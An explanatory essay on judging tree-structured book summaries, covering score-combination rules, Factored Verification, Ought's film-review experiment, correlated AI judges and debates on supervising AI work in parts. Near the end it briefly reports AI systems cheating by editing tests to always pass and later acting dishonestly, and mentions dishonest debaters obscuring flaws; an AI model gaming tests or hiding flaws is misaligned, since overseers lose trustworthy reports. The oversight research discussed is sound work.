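Suppose judges score each step from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be sound. The weakest-step rule uses the lowest step score as the score for the whole tree. The product rule multiplies all the step scores. The average divides their sum by the number of steps. The geometric mean takes a root of their product, such as the fifth root for five steps.

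The table compares the rules when every step scores 0.95 and when one step drops to 0.01.

| Rule | 5 steps, all sound | 5 steps, one bad | 220 steps, all sound | 220 steps, one bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest step | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.77 | 0.008 | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.946 |
| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

In a tree of 220 nodes, one fatal error barely changes the average. The geometric mean is meant as a compromise, and *Grounding the Score* (2026), which rates AI reasoning about images, uses it because one very low step pulls the result down. That works for five steps, but over 220, one bad step lowers the geometric mean only slightly more than it lowers the average.

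The product catches the bad step but also penalizes length. A cutoff that suits five steps would reject every tree of 220, however good.

The weakest-step rule also rejects more good summaries as trees grow, because every extra node is another chance for a judge to wrongly fail one. If judges pass each sound node 99% of the time, independently, only about 11% of flawless 220-node trees would pass (0.99^220). For 90% of them to pass, judges could wrongly fail no more than about one sound node in 2,100.

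Much of this harshness comes from nodes that have no effect on the final summary. At the same 99% rate per step, a root claim that rests on four steps would pass 96% of the time, and all 44 steps behind a summary with 20 claims would pass about 64% of the time. Following individual claims therefore makes the weakest-step rule more usable, though real checkers are less than 99% reliable. When Metropolitansky and Larson rejected a claim at the first unsupported step, only 44% of the claims they rejected were false, compared with 76% under their lenient rule.

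Researchers who score AI-written solutions to math problems step by step have compared rules for combining the scores. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), the lowest score indicated whether a solution was valid much better than either kind of average. The averages were slightly better at indicating whether a solution contained unnecessary steps, possibly because those scores were noisier and averaging reduces noise. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the average did slightly better even on correctness, but used the lowest score because a single error invalidates a proof.

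Accuracy in a summary is like validity in a proof, because one false sentence can spoil the result. Coverage is more a matter of degree, so an average may suit it better. But no rule for combining scores can detect decomposition loss. In the invented novel about the two sisters, every node would get full marks for coverage, so the lowest score, the product and both averages would all be 1, even though the final summary missed the theme of the book.

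### Multiplying probabilities in Factored Verification

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, used the product rule to find unsupported statements in summaries. A language model splits a summary into claims, then estimates for each claim the probability that the source supports it. Their formula for the whole summary is:

*P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)*

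They flag the summary if the result falls on the wrong side of a threshold. (The paper has "greater than", evidently a slip for "less than".)

The formula assumes that the claims are right or wrong independently of one another, an assumption George and Stuhlmüller made "for simplicity". Under it, ten claims that are each 90% likely to be correct have a 35% chance of all being correct. But if all ten depended only on whether the model had identified the narrator correctly, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would be 90%. If the errors never coincided, so that exactly one claim was always wrong, the chance would be zero. The error bound for a chain of steps, described earlier, avoids this problem because it doesn't assume independence.

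Assuming independence can also cause overconfidence when several pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, as with the two earlier passages that both establish that Anna is a doctor. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe the same problem in judging whether an AI system is safe. Ten research papers may each be correct about their own results but share an assumption, and a reader who counts them as ten independent findings will be overconfident. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for splitting up supervision have no good way to recombine uncertain, correlated verdicts.

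Factored Verification still worked fairly well. George and Stuhlmüller tested it on HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with a faithful summary and one containing a subtle false statement. With GPT-4, it reached 76.2% accuracy, barely above the 75.5% GPT-4 reached by reasoning about the summary as a whole. The weaker ChatGPT gained more, rising from 61.2% to 71.2%. Asking ChatGPT to list and check all the claims in a single prompt gave only 63.3%, so checking them separately accounted for most of the gain.

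ChatGPT gave only yes-or-no answers, which the method treated as 1 or 0. A product of ones and zeros is 1 only if every claim passes, so in that test the product rule gave the same results as the weakest-step rule.

George and Stuhlmüller also used the method on summaries of scientific abstracts and checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They agreed with every "supported" verdict but with only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. Under a rule that fails a summary for one unsupported claim, those mistaken verdicts would fail many sound summaries.

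Some of the real errors they found were in the connections between claims, such as an implied link between two unrelated findings. If the program separates the findings and drops the link, each part can pass. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it reviewed that guarantees splitting a claim into its smallest parts will preserve truth.

### Asking several judges about each step

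Giving each node to several judges and following the majority can reduce mistaken rejections. If three judges each wrongly fail 1% of sound nodes, and their errors are independent, the majority wrongly fails about 0.03%. About 94% of flawless trees would then pass, up from 11% with a single judge.

In practice, judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI models from seven developers a task close to a strict local judgment, deciding whether one short text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

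*Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% that would have been expected if their errors were independent. Some of the texts were ambiguous even to people, so not all of these were clear mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss with ten other models, whose votes were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes.

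People did better, with Kohli estimating that the votes of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. Human judges of a summary tree would still make some mistakes in common, because they all see the same limited input. For example, if a passage makes a request to dance sound like a marriage proposal, a larger panel will mostly repeat the mistake.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

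In January 2020, Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones. Stuhlmüller, who later co-wrote the paper on Factored Verification, was one of the researchers. The experiment used no AI models.

An expert, an Ought employee, read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a tree of evidence for the claim, whether it was true or false. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

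Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims supported the main claim and quotations supported each subclaim, so there were several steps to judge. One judge might see a subclaim and its quotations and rate how likely the subclaim was to be true. Another might see the main claim and its subclaims and rate the main claim assuming all the subclaims were true. Neither saw the review or the rest of the tree.

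Ought built trees for 51 reviews and focused on the 49 that had at least four judgments for every step. Of these, 24 had true main claims and 25 had false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgments across the three depths, including 1,552 on the 207 steps at depth 2.

To combine the judgments, Ought first scored each step at a chosen percentile of the judges' ratings. The 50th percentile is the middle rating, and the 1st is almost the lowest. It then applied the weakest-step rule, accepting a claim only if every step scored above a chosen threshold.

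Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

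At depth 2, the combined verdicts rejected all but one of the false claims and more than half of the true ones. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so it considered this a reasonable tradeoff. Rejecting every claim would have given 0.51 accuracy. Ought didn't find a clear difference between depth 1 and depth 2, so the benefit may have come from seeing quotations at all rather than from splitting the argument into more steps.

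These figures are also the best that Ought could get from its data. It chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the judgments, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 0.8. Other settings gave quite different results at depth 2:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
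| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The best setting in effect applies the weakest-step rule twice. A depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments on average, and one judge rating one step much below 23% was usually enough to reject the claim. A rule this sensitive to one person's opinion could easily give different results with new judges. Even with settings fixed in advance, accuracy measured on 49 trees has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

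Ratings of the same step varied widely, and judges tended to believe what they read. The average rating for most steps was above 50%, even for false claims the experts had made up, so averaging the judges' ratings would have let more false claims through. The weakest steps helped somewhat to distinguish false claims from true ones. When each step was scored by the 25th percentile of its ratings, nine trees with false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one tree with a true claim. Most of the false claims, though, had no step that weak.

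Ought listed several other problems with the experiment. The people who wrote the claims also built the trees and knew its purpose. Some judges saw more than one step of the same tree, and the instructions changed slightly during the experiment.

### Why false claims passed

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. Nine false claims passed at that setting, and in eight of them, judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

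One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history was reaching people. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Together they seem to support the claim, but none of them covered why the reviewer was pleased. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and so could not point out this gap.

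AI judges make this mistake too. In a test on news articles, Metropolitansky and Larson's checker accepted a claim that NATO and its member states had supplied weapons to Ukraine, even though the evidence covered only the member states and the checker's reasoning mentioned that gap.

Judges could in principle catch a missing piece of evidence by reading their step more carefully. In other cases the step itself was misleading. Ought described these with an inequality, where *S* is a false claim, *q* is a short quotation and *t* is the full review:

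*P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1*

Given only the quotation, the claim is more likely true than not. Given the whole review, it is almost certainly false.

For example, one claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and said the film was about "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, one of whom had graduated from college. But the evidence of their age was spread across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only 200.

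A judge who rates this claim at 60% has made no mistake, so better judges wouldn't help. A better combination rule wouldn't help either, because another film might really be about high-school students, and a reviewer might describe them in the same words. The judges would then give both claims the same scores, and any rule that used only those scores would have to treat the claims alike. The story of Smith's retirement had the same structure.

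### Why true claims failed

At the same setting, 12 true claims failed. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of these failures. Six claims failed at least partly because the evidence was too indirect to fit in a small tree.

In one film review, a long paragraph describes the rudeness a woman named Ruth puts up with, including a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her book. Ought notes that no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favorable. A few short quotations can't convey the favorable view, just as no single forgotten birthday conveys the younger sister's resentment.

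The weakest-step rule makes it especially hard to accept a claim whose support is spread across many passages. Each quotation supports the claim only weakly, so the step that depends on it gets a low score, even if the passages together would convince anyone who had read the review.

### How argument trees differ from summary trees

The person who builds an argument tree works down from a finished claim to the evidence, and can choose the most relevant passages because they have read the whole text. A model building a summary tree works up from the text, so it has to choose what to keep at each leaf before it is clear what will matter.

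This gives the argument tree an advantage when evidence is scattered. An expert who had read the sisters' novel could claim that the younger sister resents the older one and gather a dozen examples from across the book. But someone has to think of the claim first, because Ought's method can test whether a given claim is true, not whether a set of true claims leaves out something important.

An expert can also mislead a judge more easily by choosing which passages the judge sees. The "kids" and "brats" quotations were persuasive partly because the expert had picked them to support a false claim. A leaf judge in a summary tree reads a continuous passage of about 600 tokens, which might include the line about college. If that line was in a different leaf, the judge would be in the same position as Ought's judges, but with no opponent to look for it.

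The weakest-step rule also suits argument trees better than summary trees. Each subclaim in an argument tree is supposed to be needed for the main claim, so one bad step can make the argument fail. In a summary tree, a false sentence in one leaf may never reach the root.

### Whether deeper trees and better rebuttals would help

Ought expected its results to improve with larger trees and more flexible rebuttals. It proposed making each rebuttal a claim, supported by its own quotations, that an opponent could rebut in turn. It suggested that a tree of depth 5 should reliably settle more kinds of claims than one of depth 2, and hoped eventually to evaluate claims about collections of books.

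Better rebuttals would probably fix the activists example. The second expert could write "These characters are adults, since one has finished college" and support it with a short quotation. The expert could also say that no subclaim shows the reviewer was pleased about the film's politics. Both rebuttals depend on an opponent who has read the full text and noticed the problem, and the book project's judges had no such opponent.

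The weakest-step rule rejects more true claims as trees get deeper. If every claim has three subclaims, a depth-2 tree has four steps and a depth-5 tree has 121. If judges independently pass 99% of sound steps, a true claim would pass 96% of the time at depth 2 but only 30% at depth 5. At the setting Ought used to study mistakes, half of the true claims passed, which implies that its judges passed about 85% of sound steps. At that rate, practically no true claim would pass at depth 5.

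Deeper trees would therefore have to make each step much easier to judge. For 90% of true claims to pass at depth 5, judges could wrongly fail only about one sound step in 1,150. Smaller steps may well be easier to judge, but splitting a question can also make it harder. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that an opponent can't find the flawed one.

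Ought doesn't appear to have run the deeper experiment. Owain Evans (2020) announced Ought's results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* on the forum LessWrong, where a reader, Wei Dai, later asked whether they were the last. In 2022, when someone asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition, Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, replied, "Outside of Elicit, not sure," referring to the AI research assistant that Ought had turned to building.

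Other researchers have tested rebuttals, with mixed results. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people with limited access to a passage did no better when they also read counterarguments. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debates between AI systems helped people judge claims about COVID-19 without seeing the scientific sources. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), criticism from a second model helped weaker AI judges evaluate answers from stronger models.

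The judges in these studies read the arguments on both sides, while each of Ought's judges saw only one step. So the studies support Ought's hopes for better rebuttals more than its hopes for deeper trees. No published experiment appears to have built increasingly deep trees for the same claims and measured whether people who each see one step become more accurate.

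## Letting judges look beyond their own inputs

The judges in Ought's experiment who mistook adult activists for high-school students needed to know the characters' ages. The review gave them, but the rules kept the judges from reading it. Many errors in summary trees have the same cause, so an obvious fix is to show judges, or the models they judge, more than one node's input.

### Summaries of earlier pages

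The book project already did some of this by supplying summaries of earlier pages as previous context. In early tests, Wu and colleagues found that a model given these summaries was better at predicting the summaries people wrote. Adding this context takes little extra work because the earlier summaries already exist, and it helps with characters and places that they have introduced.

But previous context contains only what earlier nodes kept, and nothing from later in the book. A leaf in chapter 3 therefore gets no information from it that the hall clock will matter in the last chapter.

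A running summary, which the model revises after each chunk of the book, takes the idea further. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared running summaries with tree summaries when GPT-4 could handle only about 8,000 tokens. Across 100 new books, annotators marked 840 coherence errors in the running summaries and 353 in the tree summaries. The running summaries had more detail, which some annotators preferred. None of the annotators worked from the books, so the counts don't show which summaries were more accurate.

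### Judging each node against its stretch of the book

Wu and colleagues also described a different task for the judge, which they found appealing but didn't use. The judge would compare a node's summary with all the book text beneath that node. To navigate that text, the judge would use the lower summaries, and could read the original when needed.

In the earlier notation, with B(v) for that stretch, the judge would test Good(s(v), B(v)) instead of Good(s(v), x(v)). At the root, B(v) is the whole book, so judging the root is by definition judging the whole summary, and no induction is needed. A bad lower summary might still mislead the judge, but the judge would no longer measure accuracy against it.

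With this change, if a leaf summary named the wrong murderer, a root summary that corrected the mistake would gain reward instead of losing it. The root's reward would then measure how well the root summarizes the book, which is the true goal, instead of only how well the model performed the last step.

The alternative would also help lower in the tree. In the invented novel about two sisters, ten neighboring passages contain about six signs of resentment, all of which the leaf summaries leave out. A judge could read those ten passages in about 25 minutes, notice the pattern and fail a height-1 summary that didn't mention it. Once the height-1 summaries mention the resentment, judges higher up can see it too, so judges could catch this theme without anyone reading the whole novel. The clock is harder to catch, because only someone who knows the last chapter can tell that the remark in chapter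 3 matters.

The summarizing model would need the same access as the judge. If it sees only leaf summaries that omit the resentment, it can only guess at the theme. Ten passages come to about 6,000 tokens, three times what GPT-3 could handle, which is one reason Wu and colleagues set the idea aside. Models with longer context windows have since removed that obstacle, but the idea would still require extra software and make the judges' task harder, as Wu and colleagues also noted.

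The main drawback is reading time. If judges read everything beneath every node in a tree of height 3, they read the book four times between them, and the root judge alone needs 12 hours. Looking up passages only when needed takes much less time. If a root summary makes 20 claims and the judge reads one leaf passage for each, the reading takes about 50 minutes.

Lookups also have weaknesses. A judge who opens the book only when something seems wrong will miss plausible errors, such as the false marriage proposal, unless the judge also checks some claims at random. Consulting the book can also lead a judge to pass claims that should fail, as sometimes happened under Metropolitansky and Larson's lenient rule. And lookups do little for coverage, because a judge doesn't know where to look for missing content.

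Even a correct reward at the root would not train the model to keep clues in its leaf summaries if no reward passed between nodes. Wu and colleagues left open whether training episodes should cover more of the tree. Longer episodes would train the model on inputs closer to those it gets in use, but on fewer trees for the same amount of compute.

### Questions between nodes

Suppose a man named Daniel comes home in chapter 2, but the summary of chapter 1 doesn't mention him. The previous context doesn't include who he is, but a model that has read chapter 1 can answer that question.

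Wu and colleagues sketched a general procedure that would allow such questions. At each step, the model either completes its task or requests one subtask, receives the result and decides again. Because it makes one request at a time, each request can build on earlier results. The book project used a restricted version in which a fixed program made all the requests and could request only a summary of the next chunk.

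Asking questions can supply missing context. "Who is telling this story?" might have kept the model from confusing Mo with the narrator of *In an Instant*, and "Is Smith still alive?" would have kept a summary from reporting the dead politician's retirement. But this works only if some node asks the question. When a passage reads like a marriage proposal, neither the model nor the judge has a reason to ask whether the man only wants to dance. A theme made of small details has the same problem, and Wu and colleagues doubted that a better way of splitting the task would solve it.

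The amount of computation depends on how many nodes each question is sent to. If each of 200 leaves produced one question and the program sent it to every other leaf, the model would read nearly 40,000 passages instead of 200. A search program could send each question to a few likely passages, though it might pick the wrong ones. Someone also has to judge each answer.

Unrestricted questions would also break the proof that accuracy carries up the tree, because an answer about chapter 2 could rely on an answer about chapter 9 that itself relies on the answer about chapter 2. Requiring every answer to follow from passages of the book, not from other answers, would prevent this.

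### Building the tree around a question

A program can also give every node the same question from the start. Wu and colleagues tried this with NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about books and film scripts. At each node, they told the model to answer the question from the text it had, or to summarize the relevant information if it found no answer.

They checked 100 questions themselves. The trees built around a question gave correct answers to 29, while the final summaries from ordinary trees contained enough information to answer only 10. Another 8 and 12, respectively, were partly answerable or could be inferred. The check was small, and many of the questions seemed to be paired with the wrong book, so no method could have answered all 100.

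The question helps because it shows the judge of each leaf what matters. If the question is "How does the detective break the alibi?", the judge of the leaf about the hall clock can expect the summary to mention the clock. For the novel in which the brother inherits the house, the question would be different, and the judge could give a different verdict on the same passage.

A more recent test suggests how much it helps to know the question when summarizing. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) had the model Qwen3.5-Flash answer questions about documents of about 15,000 tokens. Its accuracy was 72.6% with the full document, 93.0% with only a short summary that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written for the question, and 96.7% with both. Accuracy also rose to 85.9% when Qwen wrote the summary itself, so the gain probably didn't come only from Claude being a better reader. The summaries weren't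 made in trees, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit remains after several levels of merging.

The main drawback is that each question needs its own tree. Thirty questions about one novel would take about 6,600 node summaries instead of 220, and judges would have to check a different tree for each question.

Someone also has to supply the questions. The solution to a mystery can suggest them, so a program could build an ordinary tree, take questions from the ending and build a second tree to look for the clues. The sisters' resentment is harder to catch this way, because the ordinary tree gives no hint of it. Asking the same question of every novel, such as "How do the main characters feel about each other?", would help keep the late replies and forgotten birthdays in the leaf summaries. But a fixed list of such questions helps only with the kinds of theme its author anticipated.

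### Changing what each part returns

Task fidelity is the share of quality that remains when every part is perfect. Judging nodes cannot raise it, but asking the parts for something different can. For example, the planner that Xu and colleagues used asked each worker for its two smallest numbers. The planner can also try its instructions on a few examples with known answers and revise them.

Xu and colleagues compared the planner's instructions with simple ones that had each worker solve the problem for its own chunk. The planner's instructions worked better for finding numbers by rank and for answering multiple-choice questions about long texts.

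A planner can also cause information to be lost. One of their sample questions was how people planned to dress for a master's graduation, with four possible answers. The planner told each worker to "focus only on any details in your data relevant to one specific option". A worker that chose formal robes would leave out people in its chunk who planned to wear business clothes, so the manager couldn't compare the totals. A local judge who checked only whether the worker had followed its instructions would pass its summary. Someone who understands the whole task therefore has to judge the instructions as well.

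A plan is easy to write, but improving it requires examples with known answers. For novels, these would be judgments from people who had read the books, at 12 hours or more per book. A few judgments might still help a lot, since one set of instructions can serve many novels. A reader who noticed that several summaries had missed a relationship could add an instruction to report small signs of affection or resentment in every later leaf summary.

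Xu and colleagues have some evidence that a few examples can be enough, at least for choosing chunk size. In five of six combinations of model and task, trying each size on five documents led to a score within 0.01 of the best found by a full search. For summaries, though, the score measured shared words, so it is weak evidence about themes.

### Returning to the source when merging

Another repair gives passages from the source text to the nodes that merge summaries. Ou and Lapata tested it on 194 novels published after 2022 and 151 sets of US court documents, using two sizes of Llama 3.1. In one version, each merging step received the lower summaries and selected source passages. In another, it received only the passages.

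They selected passages by extracting important sentences with a separate program, searching for passages similar to the lower summary, or keeping the passages the model cited most as it wrote.

The table gives the larger model's results on the novels, with sentence extraction as the selection method. The first score combines the share of the summary's facts that an expert-written summary supports with the share of the expert's facts that the summary includes. The second score, from AlignScore, the automatic checker that examines sentences separately, measures how well the book itself supports the summary. Higher is better for both.

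| Method | Match with expert summary | Support in the book |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, with long books cut short | 35.2 | 57.9 |
| Ordinary tree | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Tree with summaries and passages | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| Tree with passages only | 23.5 | 59.7 |

Adding passages to the summaries improved both scores slightly. Using passages alone greatly lowered the match with the expert summary. Ou and Lapata found that the resulting summaries often dwelt on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes, because passages take more words than summaries to convey the same event and leave less room for other events. When they gave the smaller model four times as much room for passages, its score rose from 23.3 to 27.9, still well below the 38.4 it reached with both summaries and passages.

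AlignScore ranked the methods differently. Its highest score, 78.4, went to a passages-only tree that used citations, but that tree had one of the worst matches with the expert summaries. Ou and Lapata therefore checked claims about one novel, Lucy Score's *Things We Hide from the Light*, by hand. The book fully supported 72.7% of the claims from the tree with summaries and extracted passages, 59.1% from the ordinary tree and 48.8% from the tree with extracted passages only. The first two figures are 16 and 13 supported claims out of 22, so the improvement may amount to three claims in one book.

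Source passages would help a judge most when a summary has dropped a link or a condition. A judge who saw Romeo's full answer to Juliet next to the summary "Romeo says that he is neither" would notice what was missing. The method is less helpful for coverage because each merging step can choose only from passages that the steps below it selected. If the leaf doesn't select the remark about the clock, no higher node can recover it. Merging also takes more compute, since each step has a longer input.

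References to the source require less reading, because a judge opens only the passages that seem worth checking. *TreeReader* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that summarizes a scientific paper section by section in a tree and attaches a reference to each key point. A reader can hover over the end of a point to see its source. In a study with five researchers, the program made skimming and looking for specific information more efficient than a standard PDF reader. Five people are too few to show how reliably readers would catch errors this way.

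Writing accurate references is also hard for models. On novels, asking the larger Llama model to cite its sources in an ordinary tree lowered its match with the expert summaries from 42.2 to 38.8. References work best for isolated facts, as Wu and colleagues noted about tracing claims down their own tree. A statement that a marriage failed slowly may need 20 references, and an event the summary omits has no reference to check.

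### Reading the whole book at once

A model whose context window fits an entire novel can summarize it without a tree. It can connect the clock in chapter 3 with the alibi in the last chapter because both are in its input, though it may not do so reliably.

Older comparisons don't settle which method is better. In Ou and Lapata's test, the tree beat the single pass, but the model's limit was 128,000 tokens and the novels averaged 133,000, so the single pass often missed the end of the book. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, splitting improved summaries at some chunk sizes and worsened them at others.

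*Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, the closest comparison from 2026, tested question answering instead of summarization. Its method searches a text through a hierarchy of sections. With this method, the model answered 81.0% of questions correctly, which was not significantly different from its accuracy with the full text, while reading about a quarter as much. With an ordinary search for similar passages, it answered 70.4% correctly. But the texts were only 5,000 to 7,000 tokens long, and a model that knows the question can search for what it needs. On whole novels, the hierarchy was slightly better than ordinary search for questions that required combining information, but worse for questions about a single fact.

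Other studies have found weaknesses in how models handle long texts. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries of scientific papers were more faithful than the models' on average, by 0.26 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.57 for the longest third. The gap in informativeness grew from 0.18 to 0.54. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared human and AI summaries of 150 novels and found that the models gave too much attention to endings. The judges in the book project had reported the opposite, that the tree's summaries focused too much on earlier material. The models are years apart, so the summarizing method may not explain the difference, but reading everything at once evidently doesn't guarantee balanced coverage.

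Famous books can make single-pass reading look better than it is, because models can draw on what they remember of them. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that models wrote from the full text of 25 well-known books with summaries they wrote from memory. AI judges usually preferred the summaries written from the text, but for some books, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, they often preferred the ones written from memory. A fair comparison of trees with single passes would need new novels, the same current model for both methods, and ratings from people who had read the books. No such comparison appears to have been published.

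Training a single-pass summarizer also brings back the problem of judging, because someone or something has to reward its summaries. Wu and colleagues mentioned that such a model could learn by imitating a tree's summaries. It would then also learn to leave out what the tree leaves out.

### Searching the book by program

A model can write programs to search a long text instead of reading it in one pass. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the text outside the model's context window. At first the model receives little more than the text's length and its opening. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts out pieces and sends them, with specific questions, to other copies of a model. The program stores the answers, and the model can read some of them and write more code before giving its final answer.

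Unlike the book project's program, this one can split the text differently for each task and return to the original at any time. The table compares it with two other methods, with GPT-5 as the main model. In the running-summary method, a smaller model condenses the text whenever the context window fills.

| Task | Length in tokens | One pass | Running summary | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
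| Combine facts from several documents | 6–11 million | 0 (too long) | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| Label nearly every entry and combine the labels | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| Find pairs of entries that fit a description | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

The last two tasks resemble finding the letter that appears most often across three lists. Each entry matters only in combination with others, so a summary written in advance is likely to drop what the answer depends on. A program can check every entry and keep an exact count. It could also check how the younger sister treats the older one in each scene of the sisters' novel, and add up the results. But the model would first have to identify the relationship as possibly important, whereas the tasks in the table specified what to look for. The study did not test summaries of novels.

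The method can also be expensive and unstable. On the labeling task, it cost $0.43 per question on average, compared with $0.14 for one pass, and some runs cost far more. Letting the copies write programs and call further copies raised GPT-5's score on the pairs task from 58.0 to 76.0, but Qwen3-Coder did worse on several tasks, partly because of errors in its code. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that deeper recursion severely lowered their performance and led to redundant calls.

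### Whether a model can be the whole-book judge

A model with access to the entire book could, in principle, replace the person who spends 12 hours reading it. It could judge the whole summary directly, or use a program to look up each claim and then check the chapters for omissions.

So far, the evidence doesn't support relying solely on a judge that reads the whole book in one pass. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught fewer than a third of the false claims when it read whole books. Yang and Jin advised against rating novels in a single pass until models improved significantly. Both tests used models that are now well out of date.

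*LongNovel* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models received up to about 100,000 tokens of a novel with a summary and had to decide whether the summary contained serious errors, as half of the 600 summaries did. The study found the task challenging for the models of the time, but stronger ones have appeared since. It also tested only accuracy. Its eight types of error include wrong names, reversed causes and invented events, but not important omissions, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can judge coverage.

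To test a whole-book judge properly, researchers would need people to read new novels, note the false claims and important omissions in summaries of them, and compare their notes with the judge's findings. That would take many hours per book, but a judge that did well could then evaluate summaries of other books without a human reader. The researchers would have to repeat the test periodically, because a summarizer trained to score well with this judge might learn to make the kinds of errors it misses.

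Until then, a model's objections to a summary are more useful than its approval, because people can check the objections. If the model objects that the summary misses the younger sister's resentment and lists a dozen passages, someone who hasn't read the novel can read them in half an hour and judge whether the objection is sound. If it reports that nothing important is missing, people have no such passages to check. A second model could look for objections the first one missed, as in debate between AI systems, but if it finds none either, only a person who reads the book can confirm that both models are right.

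## What the answer means for supervising AI work in parts

Someone who doubts a book summary can check it by reading the book, which takes 12 hours, but nobody can check a million lines of code or years' worth of AI research that way. OpenAI intended the book project as practice for supervising such work, and researchers disagree about whether supervising it in parts can succeed.

### The dispute over splitting problems

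Paul Christiano, who worked on the book project, thought it was valuable mainly because training needs about the same number of human judgments for long books as for short ones, or at most slightly more. A method like that can still work on tasks so large that people can't evaluate even one finished example. He regarded the simple tree as a first baseline and expected a model trained on whole summaries to write better ones. In hindsight, he thought the project should probably have gone straight to more complicated ways of splitting the task, such as letting nodes ask each other questions.

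Christiano expected that without better ways of splitting work, people would fall back on whatever they can measure about the whole. For instance, they might reward a plan for scoring well when carried out, rather than for having steps that looked sound beforehand. A model can raise such a score in ways nobody wanted. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, note that AI systems trained in slightly misconfigured programming environments often cheat, for example by editing the tests to always pass. Some of these systems later behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

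John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks splitting fails as a general strategy. He accepts that some problems split well, as assembly lines show, and is more hopeful about mathematics than about most other work. But making powerful AI safe involves many subproblems, and a strategy that relies on splitting has to split all of them. It would fail if people couldn't split even one essential subproblem without missing something important.

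Wentworth's evidence comes mostly from ordinary work. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows how to write one. Together they usually produce a worse contract than an owner with legal training would, although people have had centuries of financial incentive to close that gap. Wentworth also cites an experiment by Ought in which people worked on a programming puzzle in turns of a few minutes each and made little cumulative progress.

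Rohin Shah, who also works on AI alignment, replied that human organizations are a poor guide. Employees have their own aims, while copies of one AI model could all pursue the same task. A company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, but developers could train one model in an elaborate procedure and then copy it. Iterated amplification could also imitate organizations far larger than any existing one. If each agent asks two subquestions, a hundred rounds approximate an organization of about 2^100 agents.

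Wentworth found the point about procedures persuasive but not the one about size, since organizations seem to have worse problems as they grow. Wentworth also argued that shared aims don't remove every problem, because when many people pass messages upward, the most striking ones tend to get through whether or not they are true. In a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*, the false marriage proposal would have the same advantage over the dance.

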